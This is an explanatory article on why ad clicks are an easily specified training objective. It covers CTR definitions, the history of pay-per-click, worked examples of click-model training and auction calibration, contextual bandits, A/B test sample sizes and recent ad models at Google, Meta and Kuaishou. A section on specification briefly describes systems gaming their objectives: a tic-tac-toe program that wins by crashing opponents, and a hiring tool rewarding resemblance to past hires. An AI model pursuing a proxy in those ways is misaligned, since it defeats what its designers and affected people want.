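# Maximising advertisement clicks: why easily specified objectives train well, and what pursuing them does

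## What makes an objective easy to specify?

Machine learning is a way of building software that improves at a task by adjusting itself to data. Every such system needs an objective, which is the quantity its builders train it, or set it, to increase. Some objectives are very hard to express in a form a computer can use, but the usual example of an easy one, the number of clicks on advertisements, takes a line of code. Companies have ranked advertisements by clicks for more than two decades, so there is a long record of what happens when software pursues an easily specified objective.

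Suppose a website shows one advertisement for running shoes to 1,000 people, and 12 of them click on it. An impression is one showing of an advertisement or other item to one person, so this advertisement has had 1,000 impressions. Its click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions, which is 12 ÷ 1,000, or 1.2%. Google gives the same formula in *Clickthrough rate (CTR)*, a help page for advertisers, and calls a high rate a good indication that people find an advertisement helpful and relevant. If one of the 12 then buys a pair of shoes, that purchase is a conversion, the action an advertiser pays to bring about. For another advertiser, the conversion might be a sign-up.

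The software that chose to show these people shoes, and not a holiday or a loan, is a ranking system, which chooses and orders the items or advertisements that a person sees. Its builders may make clicks the objective, but the training program tries to reduce a different number, the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was for each example. If the model put the chance of a click at 1% and the person did not click, the usual logarithmic formula gives a loss of about 0.01. If the person did click, the loss is about 4.6. Google's *Measuring success*, a guide for engineers, distinguishes business metrics, such as CTR or revenue, from model metrics. A lower loss means only that the model predicts clicks better. Clicks go up when the ranking system uses those predictions to decide what to show.

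The shoe company wants sales, and it uses clicks as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what it wants. Websites and apps record many other kinds of behaviour that can serve as proxies, such as likes, shares and viewing time. All of this behaviour, including clicks, is called engagement.

### What "easily specified" requires

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) defines specification as telling a machine learning system precisely what its designers want from it. An objective is easy to specify only if a formula can score it from data that computers already record, without a person judging each case, and if the people who rely on the score agree on what counts.

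Clicks easily pass the first two tests. The formula just adds them up, and recording them requires no human judgment. When someone clicks on the shoe advertisement, the browser sends a request to the publisher's server, which logs it and redirects the browser to the shoe company's site.

Agreeing on a definition of a click took longer. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body for online advertising, began work on one in August 2006, according to Daily Research News Online's *IAB to Define The Click* (2006). It finished nearly three years later, with help from more than thirty companies, including Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. The resulting *Click Measurement Guidelines* (2009) run to 27 pages.

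Suppose the server's raw log for the shoe advertisement held 16 clicks. Two were the second halves of accidental double-clicks, one came from a browser that fetched the shoe company's page in advance in case the user wanted it, and one came from an automated program. The IAB's rules exclude all four, which leaves 12. A click can count even if the advertiser's page then fails to load, because the publisher's server cannot detect that when it counts the click. The rules also let publishers choose between counting at most one click per impression and counting repeat clicks once a set interval has passed. With the second method, a CTR can exceed 100%. Two publishers can therefore both follow the standard and report different totals for the same behaviour.

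Counting impressions also requires rules. IAB's *Desktop Display Impression Measurement Guidelines* (2017) require the advertisement to have loaded, and tell publishers to filter out invalid traffic and record the impression as late in delivery as possible. An impression counted this way shows that the advertisement was delivered to a browser, but not that anyone looked at it.

The IAB defines click fraud partly by the clicker's lack of any intention to browse the site legitimately or buy anything. Yet it concedes that true user intent "can rarely be known", so some fraudulent clicks will go undiscovered. The industry accepted this limitation, and domain-b's *IAB releases Click Measurement Guidelines report* (2009) quotes the IAB's research director calling the agreement "a huge win for the industry". Buyers and sellers could trade on a count they both accepted, even if it contained errors.

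A win at chess is easier to specify than a click. The score is 1, ½ or 0, a short program can recognise checkmate, and players everywhere accept the same laws of the game. Passing software tests is almost as easy to specify. A test suite is a set of small programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected answer. Once somebody has written the suite, it produces a count of passes with no further judgement. However, a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that the tests' author never thought of.

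Good journalism has no such formula. An editor could list qualities such as accuracy, importance and fairness to the people written about, but somebody would have to read each article to score it, and competent editors would weigh the qualities differently. Newspapers automatically record page views and new subscriptions, but these don't measure how good the journalism is. A user's long-term welfare is also hard to specify, and measuring it takes years. A company could ask its users in ten years how satisfied they are with their lives, but people who have thought hard about welfare still disagree on whether to ask about satisfaction, health or success in one's own plans.

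It is only sometimes easy to check whether advice is sound. Anyone can check advice on the dose of a common medicine against a reference table. Advice on whether to leave a job is harder to check, because nobody sees how the other choice would have gone, and good advice sometimes turns out badly through bad luck. The adviser can always ask the person advised for a rating, but it mostly reflects whether the person liked the advice.

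### Writing a goal down, measuring it and wanting it

The phrase "easy to specify" conflates three questions: whether the goal can be written down, whether it can be measured easily, and whether it is what people want. A goal can do well on one and badly on another.

Incremental sales, the sales that would not have happened without the shoe advertisement, are easy to define but expensive to measure. No server log shows how many of the buyers would have come anyway. To find out, the company has to run an experiment in which it withholds the advertisement from some people at random.

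A formula for a backflip would be awkward to write, but a person can recognise one in a few seconds. Rudner and Toner describe an experiment in which people compared pairs of videos of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from a few hundred of these choices. The goal was fairly easy to measure, but it wasn't easily specified in the full sense because people still had to do the judging.

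Then there are goals that anyone can write down and measure for almost nothing, and that turn out not to be what anyone wanted. Rudner and Toner mention a tic-tac-toe program that evolved to win by making moves that crashed its opponent's software. By the formula those were wins. Their example from business is a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants from one to five stars, trained on the résumés of people the company had already hired. The target was exact and the data were to hand, but what the tool learned to reward was resemblance to past hires, and it marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". (How far Amazon used the tool in practice is unclear.)

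Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels at which such failures appear. The ideal specification is a full description of what the designers want, which for the shoe advertisement might be to show running shoes to people who would be glad to have bought them. The design specification is the proxy they write into the system, in this case to get as many clicks as possible. The revealed specification is how the system behaves once it is running, which could include showing a misleading offer that people click on and regret. When engineers call clicks easy to specify, they mean only the design specification.

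The levels are hard to bring together partly because some goals are too complex to describe in equations and designers do not foresee every situation a system will meet, Rudner and Toner write. They add that a simple goal can be hard to learn if reaching it takes many decisions in a row, which is why winning at chess is harder to train for than getting a click, even though it is easier to state. Another reason is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its purpose once people make it a target.

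Engineers who build these systems know that the proxy and the goal differ. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide by one of the largest sellers of advertising, recommends a simple, observable and attributable metric as a first objective, and warns readers not to confuse it with the ultimate health of the system. This is sensible advice for a team that needs a first objective, but it means that ease of measurement influences the choice before anyone has settled what the system is for.

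A further difficulty in advertising is that the parties want different things. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006), in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, observed that internet advertising has no unit that is natural for everyone. Advertisers would like to pay for each customer who buys. For the search engine, the natural measure is revenue per search, which corresponds to charging each time an ad is shown. They describe payment per click as a middle ground between the two. The person searching wants to find what they searched for, but has no part in setting the price.

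### How the click became the standard measure

On 27 October 1994 HotWired, the online affiliate of *Wired* magazine, went live with banner advertisements from twelve brands, shown as strips across the top of the page. The price did not depend on clicks. In Digiday's oral history *‘The beginning of a giant industry’*, former staff recalled charging $10,000 a month because a page in the print magazine cost about that much, and promising advertisers no particular amount of traffic.

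People counted clicks on early banners roughly and by hand. Digiday's *How the Banner Ad Was Born* reports that the founder of AT&T's agency remembered a CTR of 44% for the company's banner, and CBS News (2009) gave 78% for a campaign that began on HotWired the same day. Both figures rest on participants' memories of a small and curious audience, so they deserve some caution. The head of the agency's media department recalled getting log files from publishers and searching them for the advertisement's image file with a highlighter pen. The high rates did not last. A seller of early Yahoo banners told Digiday that his started at 15% and soon began to drop.

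Television broadcasters estimated their audiences, whereas each click on a banner ad left a record. PPC Land, a trade news site, credits this with making the click the founding currency of online advertising.

Sellers of advertising moved from flat fees to a price per thousand impressions, usually under contracts worth at least a few thousand dollars a month. As click rates fell, some advertisers asked to pay only for clicks. The advertising networks resisted because, according to a contributor to a National Academies volume, they could not forecast their revenue from such deals. The dispute was over who should carry the risk that nobody responds to an advertisement, which payment per click moves from the advertiser to the seller.

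Search engines were in a better position to accept payment per click, since a person who types "running shoes" has already shown some interest. Edelman and colleagues date the first auctions of search keywords by the click to 1997, when GoTo (later Overture) introduced them. Advertisers named the most they would pay, the highest bidder's link went to the top, and GoTo billed the advertiser automatically each time someone clicked. Google's AdWords charged per impression when it launched in 2000, according to Search Engine Land's *2000 In Review*, and Google introduced its pay-per-click system, AdWords Select, only in February 2002.

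Google also used CTR to rank advertisements. It multiplied each bid by a quality score, which at first was simply the estimated CTR. Until then, CTR had mainly been used to report how an advertisement had done. Now an estimate of future clicks helped determine which advertisement appeared and what its owner paid, so a more accurate estimate was worth money to Google. By 2005 the company's revenue was $6.14 billion, more than 98% of it from auctions of this type.

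The market has since grown well beyond search. PwC's *Global entertainment and media advertising revenues to hit US$1.4 trillion in 2030* (2026) puts worldwide internet advertising at $755.6 billion in 2025, up 12.2% in a year. Many video and banner advertisements still sell by the impression rather than by the click. Search is the largest format in the United States, with 38.8% of revenue in IAB's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026), and it includes the paid listings that advertisers pay for only when someone clicks.

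## How is a system trained to win clicks on advertisements?

A ranking system trained to win clicks learns from its own log. It shows an advertisement and logs whether the person clicked, which gives it a training example. A training program uses the example to adjust the model that predicts clicks. The adjusted model then helps to choose the next advertisements, and the system logs the results of showing those too. Engineers at Google described this cycle in detail for the company's search advertising in 2013 and 2022.

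### From an impression to a prediction

*On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022), the more recent of Google's two accounts, gives the example of someone searching for "yarn for sale". The model might estimate a click-through rate (CTR) of 15.3% for an advertisement from yarn-site-1.com and 10.4% for one from yarn-site-2.com. When Google shows an advertisement, the server logs the impression with a label, which is 1 if the person clicks and 0 if not.

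To make an estimate, the system first turns the impression into a list of numbers, called features, that describe the query, the advertisement and the context. Many features are 1 if a fact is true and 0 if it is false. One might record whether the headline contains the word "yarn", and another whether the search came from Canada. The list can have billions of entries, but typically only hundreds are non-zero for any one impression, according to Google's earlier account, *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013).

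The 2013 model used logistic regression, which gives every feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features that apply, and converts the total, s, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose three features apply to the first yarn shop's advertisement. A constant that applies to every impression has a weight of −2.40. A feature for "yarn" appearing in both the query and the headline has a weight of 0.50, and one for searches made on a phone has a weight of 0.19. The total is −1.71, which the formula converts to 0.153, or 15.3%.

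### How one click changes the weights

The training program now compares the prediction with the label using the logistic loss, which is −ln(p) if the person clicked and −ln(1 − p) if they did not, where p is the predicted probability of a click. With a prediction of 15.3%, the loss is 1.88 after a click and 0.17 after no click. The loss is higher after a click because the model gave that outcome a low probability.

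The program then moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. For logistic regression, it subtracts the label from the prediction, multiplies the result by the feature's value and by a small number called the learning rate, and subtracts that product from the weight. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no click, each of the three weights falls by 0.0153, and the prediction for the next identical impression is 14.7%. After a click, each weight would rise by 0.0847, and the next prediction would be 18.9%.

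When the model predicts 15.3%, a click changes the weights about five and a half times as much as a non-click. If the true CTR is also 15.3%, non-clicks are about five and a half times as common, so the rises and falls in the prediction cancel out on average and it stays close to 15.3%. If people click less often than that, the falls outweigh the rises and the prediction drifts down. The model therefore learns a probability even though every label is a 0 or a 1. The average loss is also lowest when the prediction matches the true CTR. With a true CTR of 15.3%, it is 0.428 for a model that predicts 15.3%, 0.486 for one that predicts 30%, and 0.502 for one that predicts 5%.

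Choosing the learning rate takes some care. In a talk on their system, McMahan and colleagues compared English queries in the United States, with a million training examples, and Icelandic queries in Iceland, with a hundred. A low rate would leave the Icelandic weights far from their best values, while a high one would make the American weights swing with every click. Google therefore gave each feature its own rate, which falls as examples of that feature accumulate. The engineers measured how often the model scored a random impression without a click above a random impression with one. Separate rates reduced this error by 11.2%, and the engineers considered even a 1% reduction large.

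### Why the auction needs accurate probabilities

The yarn shops pay only when someone clicks, so the expected value of showing an advertisement once is the bid multiplied by the predicted CTR. Suppose the first shop bids $1.00 per click and the second bids $1.40. The first advertisement is worth $1.00 × 15.3%, or 15.3 cents per impression, and the second is worth $1.40 × 10.4%, or about 14.6 cents, so the first shop wins despite its lower bid. Hummel and McAfee (2017), in *Loss Functions for Predicted Click-Through Rates in Auctions for Online Advertising*, give a simpler example: an advertisement with a $2 bid is worth more than one with a $4 bid if people are more than twice as likely to click on it.

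The predictions also affect the price. In the type of auction that Edelman and colleagues analysed, the winner pays just enough per click to keep its place. Here that is 14.56 ÷ 0.153, or about 95 cents. If the model had mistakenly predicted a CTR of 5.2% for the second shop, half the original figure, the first shop would have paid only 48 cents per click, even though nobody saw the second shop's advertisement.

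For this reason the predictions have to be calibrated, which means that when the model predicts 10%, people click about 10% of the time. A model can rank the advertisements correctly by CTR and still make the wrong one win. For example, a faulty model that outputs the square root of each true CTR would give the first shop 39.1% and the second 32.2%, which is still the right order. But when the auction multiplies these by the bids, the second shop wins with a score of 45.1 cents against 39.1. A much smaller error can also change the winner. If an otherwise accurate model predicted 11.0% for the second shop instead of 10.4%, that shop would score 15.4 cents, just enough to win.

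Doubling every prediction would not change the winner or the price. However, Google often shows no advertisements, and to decide whether to show any, it has to compare the value of each advertisement with the value of an empty space. The overall level of the predictions therefore matters as well as their ratios, so Anil and colleagues require the error to be close to zero for each advertisement, not just on average.

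The logistic loss does not measure what a bad prediction costs the auction. When the second yarn shop wrongly wins, the impression is worth 0.74 cents less than it could have been, whether the model predicted 11% or 50% for that shop. The logistic loss, however, is far higher for the 50% prediction. Hummel and McAfee derived a general formula for the cost. Let b be the bid, p the true CTR, q the predicted CTR, and A the value of the best rival advertisement, which varies from auction to auction with density g(A). The expected cost is the integral of (A − bp)g(A) from A = bp to A = bq. This adds up the value lost over all the rivals for which the error changes the winner. Under realistic bids, the cost rises quickly for small errors and then flattens out.

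They considered training models on this cost directly, but its curve has flat stretches where the training program gets almost no signal about which way to move the weights. They therefore constructed an approximation without flat stretches. Training on it improved the choice of advertisements in their simulations, but they expected the gain to be small because both losses are lowest when the prediction equals the true CTR. The two losses favour different predictions only when the model is too simple to match the true CTR.

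### Training on a hundred billion examples

Google's 2022 model has billions of weights and trains on more than a hundred billion examples. It also has to handle well over a hundred thousand requests a second, because the auction can't start until the predictions arrive.

Anil and colleagues train their system by going through the log once, from the oldest example to the newest, and continuing as new examples arrive, whereas many machine learning systems go through the same training data several times in random order. What people click on changes over time, so old examples become less useful and a click-through rate (CTR) of 15.3% is only a current estimate.

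Working in time order also makes testing easy. Engineers normally set aside part of the data to test a model on examples it has not trained on. At Google, the model makes a prediction for each new example, and the program records how good the prediction was before the model trains on that example. Every example can therefore serve for both testing and training. The test also resembles the model's actual task of predicting the next clicks from past ones.

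Most impressions end without a click, and each of these adds little to the model's training. Google saves computing time by discarding many of them at random and giving extra weight to those that remain. The shoe advertisement from the previous section had 12 clicks in 1,000 impressions, so 988 impressions had no click. If the program keeps one in ten of these, about 99 remain, and a model trained on this sample would predict a CTR of almost 11%. The program therefore counts each remaining non-click ten times, which brings the CTR back to 1.2%. Google also discards most examples that were easy to predict, and most advertisements so far down the page that the user probably never saw them. Together these methods cut the data to less than a quarter of its original size without a significant loss of accuracy.

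The engineers put a lot of work into making the system's predictions reproducible. If they trained the same neural network twice on the same data, the two copies were equally accurate on average, but their predictions for individual advertisements could differ by as much as 20%. The yarn shops' scores are only about 5% apart, so the winner could depend on which copy was running. The copies' predictions then diverge further, because each copy trains on the results of the advertisements it helped choose. Google reduced the difference in its own system from 17% to less than 10% by replacing a function inside the network with a smoother one.

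### How the models have changed

In 2013 Google's model was a single layer of weights, simple enough to make billions of predictions a day. Much of McMahan and colleagues' paper is about saving memory. In some of their models, half of the features appeared only once in billions of examples, so the program stored a weight for a feature only after that feature had appeared a few times.

Facebook, which then had more than 750 million daily users and a million advertisers, used a different method. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a model that combined logistic regression with decision trees, which sort examples by a series of yes-or-no questions. The combination beat either method alone by more than 3%. But the choice of features mattered most, and the best ones recorded the past behaviour of the user or the past results of the advertisement. A log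 of clicks thus supplies the model's inputs as well as its labels.

By 2022 Google had moved to a neural network with several layers, which can learn how features work in combination. It kept the logistic loss but added a ranking loss, which penalises the model for scoring an unclicked advertisement above a clicked one for the same search. Adding the ranking loss improved Anil and colleagues' main measure of accuracy by 0.81%, and they regarded anything above 0.1% as significant. But because a ranking loss only encourages the right order, it pulls the predictions away from true probabilities, and Google had to add a correction to restore calibration.

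The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou runs a system in 2026 that differs more from these models. At Google, software first finds candidate advertisements by matching keywords, and the click model then scores them. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Kuaishou's model, which generates the candidates itself. Each advertisement has a code of three numbers, which depends mainly on its content. The model produces each code one number at a time, much as a language model produces a sentence word by word, and tracks hundreds of possible codes at once. It then predicts how much revenue each advertisement would bring in.

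Kuaishou's system also has a different objective. Its training data still includes clicks, but purchases count for more, and so do the actions of users who are worth more to advertisers. Training also uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and the training program adjusts it towards those that earn more reward, which here is expected revenue. The system serves more than 400 million users and updates continually. In A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions, it raised advertising revenue by up to 4.2% over Kuaishou's previous system. The conversion rate also rose by about 10%, so in this case the extra revenue did not come from clicks that produced no conversions.

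### Clicks depend on position

People click more on advertisements at the top of a page, partly because they are more likely to see them. Suppose the top advertisement gets clicks on 10% of its impressions and the bottom one gets clicks on 4%. If everyone looks at the top position but only one person in three looks at the bottom, 12% of the people who see the bottom advertisement click on it, so it is the better advertisement even though its click rate in the raw log is lower.

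The auction makes this harder to work out because it puts the advertisements with the highest predicted CTRs at the top. Anil and colleagues imagine two models trained on such a log. The first is trained on mostly good advertisements in high positions, and wrongly learns that position is the main cause of clicks. The second is trained first on some good advertisements in low positions, and correctly learns that relevance to the query is the cause. Both make the same predictions for the usual layout, so an ordinary test doesn't reveal the difference. In use, the first model shows fewer advertisements because it gives low scores to useful ones further down the page.

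Google's model has two parts. A large network assesses the advertisement and the query, and a much smaller one assesses the position and appearance, such as bold text or an added image. The model combines their outputs to predict the click-through rate. The large network only has to run once for each advertisement, while the small one can run hundreds of times to try different layouts.

Splitting the model doesn't guarantee that each part learns the right thing, so the engineers also singled out groups of unusual cases, such as strong advertisements that appeared at the bottom of the page. They added a term to the training objective that pushes the average error on each group towards zero. The error fell by 15%, 75% and 43% on three such groups, while the overall loss rose by only 0.03%. Two copies of the model also agreed much more closely on how many advertisements to show.

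### Learning about advertisements that nobody saw

The log records a result only for advertisements that the system chose to show. If the model wrongly predicts a low CTR for a new advertisement, the advertisement loses its auctions and isn't shown, so there is no data to correct the mistake. An overestimate does get corrected, because the advertisement is shown and people don't click on it. Anil and colleagues point out that Google tries never to show irrelevant advertisements, so the training data has few examples of them, yet the model needs to predict low CTRs for them to keep them off the page. According to McMahan and colleagues, this feedback loop also means that there is no theoretical guarantee that a calibration correction will work without strong extra assumptions.

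The system has to show some items whose CTR it doesn't yet know, because more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. This means giving up some clicks now to get more later. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines has to decide how long to keep trying different ones before settling on the one that seems to pay best. In a contextual bandit, the system also gets some information before each choice, such as a website visitor's age and location.

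Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, applied this idea to the front page of Yahoo, then one of the most visited pages on the internet. Human editors maintained a pool of articles, and the algorithm had to pick one for the main position each time someone visited. A click earned a payoff of 1 and no click earned 0, so the average payoff of an article was its CTR. They measured an algorithm by its regret, the number of clicks it loses compared with always choosing the best article for each visitor. (By counting only clicks in the main position, they also avoided the problem of position.)

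The simplest bandit algorithm, ε-greedy, picks a random article a small fraction of the time and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimated CTR. This wastes some impressions on articles that have already done badly many times. Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms instead add a bonus for uncertainty to each article's estimated CTR. Suppose an article has a CTR of 4.0% after 10,000 impressions, with a margin of error of 0.2 points, and a new one has 3.5% after 150 impressions, with a margin of 1.5 points. The old article scores 4.2 and the new one scores 5.0, so the algorithm shows the new one. If its CTR is still 3.5% after 4,000 impressions, the margin will have shrunk to about 0.3, its score will be 3.8, and the algorithm will go back to the old article.

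LinUCB, the new algorithm in the Yahoo paper, does this separately for different kinds of visitor. It describes each visitor with a short list of numbers, x, based on data such as age, location and past reading on Yahoo. It then computes θᵀx + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x) for each article and shows the article with the highest score. The first term is the estimated CTR for this visitor, where θ is the article's list of weights. The second term is the bonus, which shrinks as the article appears to similar visitors because the matrix A grows. The constant α sets how much the algorithm explores.

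The table gives some of Li and colleagues' results on about 36 million visits from one week in May 2009. Each figure is the algorithm's CTR as a multiple of the CTR from choosing articles at random. The figures cover the traffic on which the algorithm used what it had learned without exploring further.

| Algorithm | Uses data about the visitor | All data | 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | No | 1.596 | 1.234 |
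| UCB | No | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| ε-greedy, with visitor data | Yes | 1.769 | 1.262 |
| LinUCB, articles learned separately | Yes | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, some weights shared between articles | Yes | 1.730 | 1.482 |

LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than plain ε-greedy (1.795 against 1.596). Most of that gain came from the data about visitors, since ε-greedy with the same data got 10.8% more clicks than plain ε-greedy. Without visitor data, the more careful exploration of UCB made no difference when there was plenty of data, but with 1% of the data it beat ε-greedy by 9.7%. The version of LinUCB that applies what it learns about one article to others beat ε-greedy by 20.1% with the same 1%. Advertising systems often have little data, because new advertisements arrive all the time and each one gets few clicks.

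Li and colleagues estimated these figures with a method called replay, without running the algorithms on live visitors. Replay needs a log from a period when the website chose articles at random. A program goes through the log one visit at a time and checks which article the new algorithm would have shown. If this matches the article the visitor saw, the program counts the visit, along with any click, and updates the algorithm with the result. Otherwise, it skips the visit. Because the original choice was random, the matching visits are a fair sample of all visits, and their CTR is an unbiased estimate of what the algorithm would have achieved live.

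*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) tested replay against live results. It used replay on a separate random log to estimate the CTRs of articles that Yahoo's live system had shown over ten days. The estimates were very close to the live figures, both for individual articles and for each day as a whole. Replay also reliably compared three algorithms that kept learning as they ran, even though Yahoo sometimes forced particular articles onto the page.

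The method needs a lot of data. With 20 articles to choose from, the algorithm's choice matches the log only one time in 20, so a log of 40 million visits yields about 2 million useful ones. An advertising system with thousands of candidates would have to discard almost all of its log. Collecting the log also loses clicks, because it requires choosing at random. In the Yahoo experiment, random choice got about 37% fewer clicks than even plain ε-greedy, and in advertising those clicks would be lost revenue.

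Companies therefore look for cheaper ways to explore. McMahan and colleagues accepted that Google must sometimes show advertisements it has little data on, and found a quick way to identify them. Each feature's learning rate falls as examples accumulate, so if an advertisement's features still have high rates, the model has had few examples to learn from. Kuaishou does some of its exploring without live users. Its advertising model proposes a wide range of advertisements, including some random ones, and a second model estimates what each would earn. This second model is a reward model, meaning that its predicted scores are used to train another model. This loses no revenue, but Xue and colleagues trained the reward model on advertisements that users had seen, so its scores are least reliable for the kinds of advertisement that Kuaishou has rarely shown.

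## Why do clicks train a system better than most other goals?

The shoe company wants sales, but purchases are much harder for its advertising system to learn from than clicks. Click labels cost nothing, arrive in great volume and usually appear within seconds. Each label is a single number tied to one decision. Clicks also make experiments cheap, and where advertisers pay by the click, better predictions earn money immediately.

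### Free labels in great volume

In many areas of machine learning, people have to write the labels. Suppose a company paid people $20 an hour to judge whether an advertisement suited the person who saw it, and each judgement took 30 seconds. Labelling a hundred billion examples, roughly what Google's click model trains on, would cost about $17 billion. Click labels add nothing to the company's costs, because it already has to record every click to bill its advertisers.

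Purchases are also easy to record, but they are much rarer than clicks. *Large-scale Causal Approaches to Debiasing Post-click Conversion Rate Estimation with Multi-task Learning* (2019) describes a log of recommendations on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, with 84 million impressions, 3.4 million clicks and 18,000 purchases. About one impression in 25 led to a click, and about one in 4,700 led to a purchase.

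A model that predicts which clicks will lead to purchases also has fewer examples in total. On Twitter, the click model could learn from every impression, but the conversion model could learn only from impressions that led to a click, sometimes less than 1% of the total, according to *An Analysis Of Entire Space Multi-Task Models For Post-Click Conversion Prediction* (2021). Those examples are a biased sample. People who click on an ad for running shoes are probably keener on them than people who don't, but the system needs a prediction for everyone before it knows who will click. One remedy is to train a model on all impressions to predict both clicks and conversions, with shared weights, so that what it learns from millions of clicks helps it predict the few purchases.

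### Feedback within seconds

People usually click within seconds of seeing an advertisement, so a click model can pick up a new trend on the day it starts. Purchases often come much later, and *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off. A system that labels its examples after one day records anyone who buys later as a non-buyer. If it waits a month, the labels are more accurate, but the model is a month behind.

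Tejera Vicente and colleagues divided the waiting period into windows and gave their model a separate output for each one. Each output, h, estimates the chance of a conversion in its window if there has been none before, and the program can train it as soon as the window ends. With three windows, the overall chance of a conversion is 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃). If the outputs are 0.5%, 0.4% and 0.2%, the overall chance is about 1.1%. Because conversions are scarce, the model also learns to predict a more common kind of engagement. It scored 21.5% better on one measure of accuracy than an earlier model that used clicks this way but ignored the delay.

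A customer may also send the shoes back. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) multiplies the chance of a conversion by the chance that no refund follows. If 2% of people buy the shoes and a quarter of the buyers return them, only 1.5% of people buy and keep them, and the company has to wait again to find out who they are.

### One number for one choice

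A training program needs a single number to reduce, and for clicks that number is the logistic loss. When a goal has several parts, somebody has to decide how much each part counts. Suppose a new version of the shoe company's system gets 5% more clicks and 2% fewer purchases. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a purchase is worth relative to a click, which isn't in the log. Kuaishou's engineers made this kind of decision when they gave purchases more weight than clicks.

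It is also easy to tell which decision led to a click. The server can match each click to the impression it came from, and nobody can click on an advertisement that the system didn't show. A purchase is harder to trace. Someone who buys a pair of shoes may have seen them in three advertisements on two websites, and may have planned to buy them anyway. Advertisers use rules to divide the credit, such as giving all of it to the last advertisement clicked, but finding out which sales the advertising caused takes a costly experiment.

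### Cheap experiments

Companies usually run an A/B test before adopting a new model. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) reports that the largest companies start more than 100 new test versions every working day. A test's length depends largely on how common the measured event is.

Let p be the usual rate of the event, d the smallest difference the company wants to detect, and n the number of impressions in each of the test's two groups. The difference between the two measured rates has a standard error, or typical random variation, of √(2p(1 − p)/n). Testers normally call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance 5% of the time if the versions are equally good. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.8 in total. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard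 errors gives n = 15.68 × p(1 − p)/d². Testers round this up to 16p(1 − p)/d², a rule of thumb common in both industry and academia, according to *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023).

Suppose the shoe company has a CTR of 1% and wants to detect a 5% relative change, from 1% to 1.05%. Then d is 0.0005, and the test needs about 630,000 impressions in each arm. If the company measures conversions instead, and 0.02% of impressions lead to one (Taobao's rate was 0.021%), d for the same relative change is only 0.00001, and the test needs about 32 million impressions in each arm. The table gives the impressions per arm for other changes.

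| Relative change to detect | CTR of 1% | Conversion rate of 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 160,000 | 8 million |
| 5% | 630,000 | 32 million |
| 2% | 4 million | 200 million |
| 1% | 16 million | 800 million |

With 100,000 impressions a day split between the two arms, the company could detect a 5% change in clicks in 13 days. Detecting the same change in conversions would take about 21 months, and its range of shoes would probably have changed by then. Both tests need about 6,400 events in each arm, and clicks reach that number about fifty times sooner. The rule assumes that impressions are independent. A/B tests normally assign people to versions, and one person's impressions tend to have similar results, so real tests may need more impressions.

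If the company stopped the conversion test at 630,000 impressions per arm, it would have only about a 6% chance of detecting the change. Small tests also produce false successes. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which a new web page supposedly raised conversions by 337%. The old page had 3 conversions from 82 visitors, and the new one had 12 from 75. They calculated that the test needed 41,642 visitors to each page to detect a 10% improvement.

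False successes are a serious problem because most new ideas fail. In Kohavi and colleagues' figures for Google Ads, Netflix and Booking.com, about one idea in ten was a real improvement. At that rate, 22% of apparent successes are false when tests have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, and 53% when that chance is 20%. A company that tests on clicks can get the larger samples needed for the higher chance of detection, so it can try more ideas and trust more of the results.

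### Predictable returns on effort

Since a pay-per-click auction depends on predicted click-through rates, the company running it can estimate how much it would earn with a more accurate model. This makes research spending easy to justify. Anil and colleagues mention that an important advertising model may have many dozens of engineers working on small improvements to it.

Google's 2022 model predicts only clicks. The systems that Meta and Kuaishou described in 2026 learn from both clicks and conversions, so their results are evidence about advertising data in general rather than clicks alone.

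*LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model at Meta that reads a user's past actions in order, much as a language model reads text. Its accuracy was measured by normalised entropy, the model's average logarithmic loss divided by the loss from always predicting the overall rate. Lower is better, and 1 means no better than that constant guess. In experiments with 30 billion training examples, each tenfold increase in computing reduced normalised entropy by roughly the same amount. The paper describes this as power-law scaling, a pattern researchers had already found in language models. (A power law gives almost equal reductions for each tenfold increase when the total change is small.) Using longer user histories gave the largest gains for the extra computing.

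Meta considers even a 0.02% reduction enough to measurably affect revenue, and the finished system achieved about 0.25%. In A/B tests it raised conversions on Facebook's Feed and Reels by 4.3%, which Xiong and colleagues value at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

One experiment compared common and rare events as inputs by giving the model histories of 1,000 events with different proportions of advertisement views and conversions. An equal mixture worked best. Normalised entropy was 0.15% higher with only views, because each view reveals little about the user, and 0.105% higher with only conversions, because 1,000 conversions go back so far that many no longer reflect what the user wants.

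Kuaishou found a similar pattern in revenue. Xue and colleagues tested four sizes of their model, from 30 million to 320 million weights, on live traffic. The smallest raised revenue by 2.13% over the company's previous system, and the largest by 4.43%. With a 160-million-weight model, tracking 1,024 candidates instead of 128 raised the gain from 2.33% to 4.21%.

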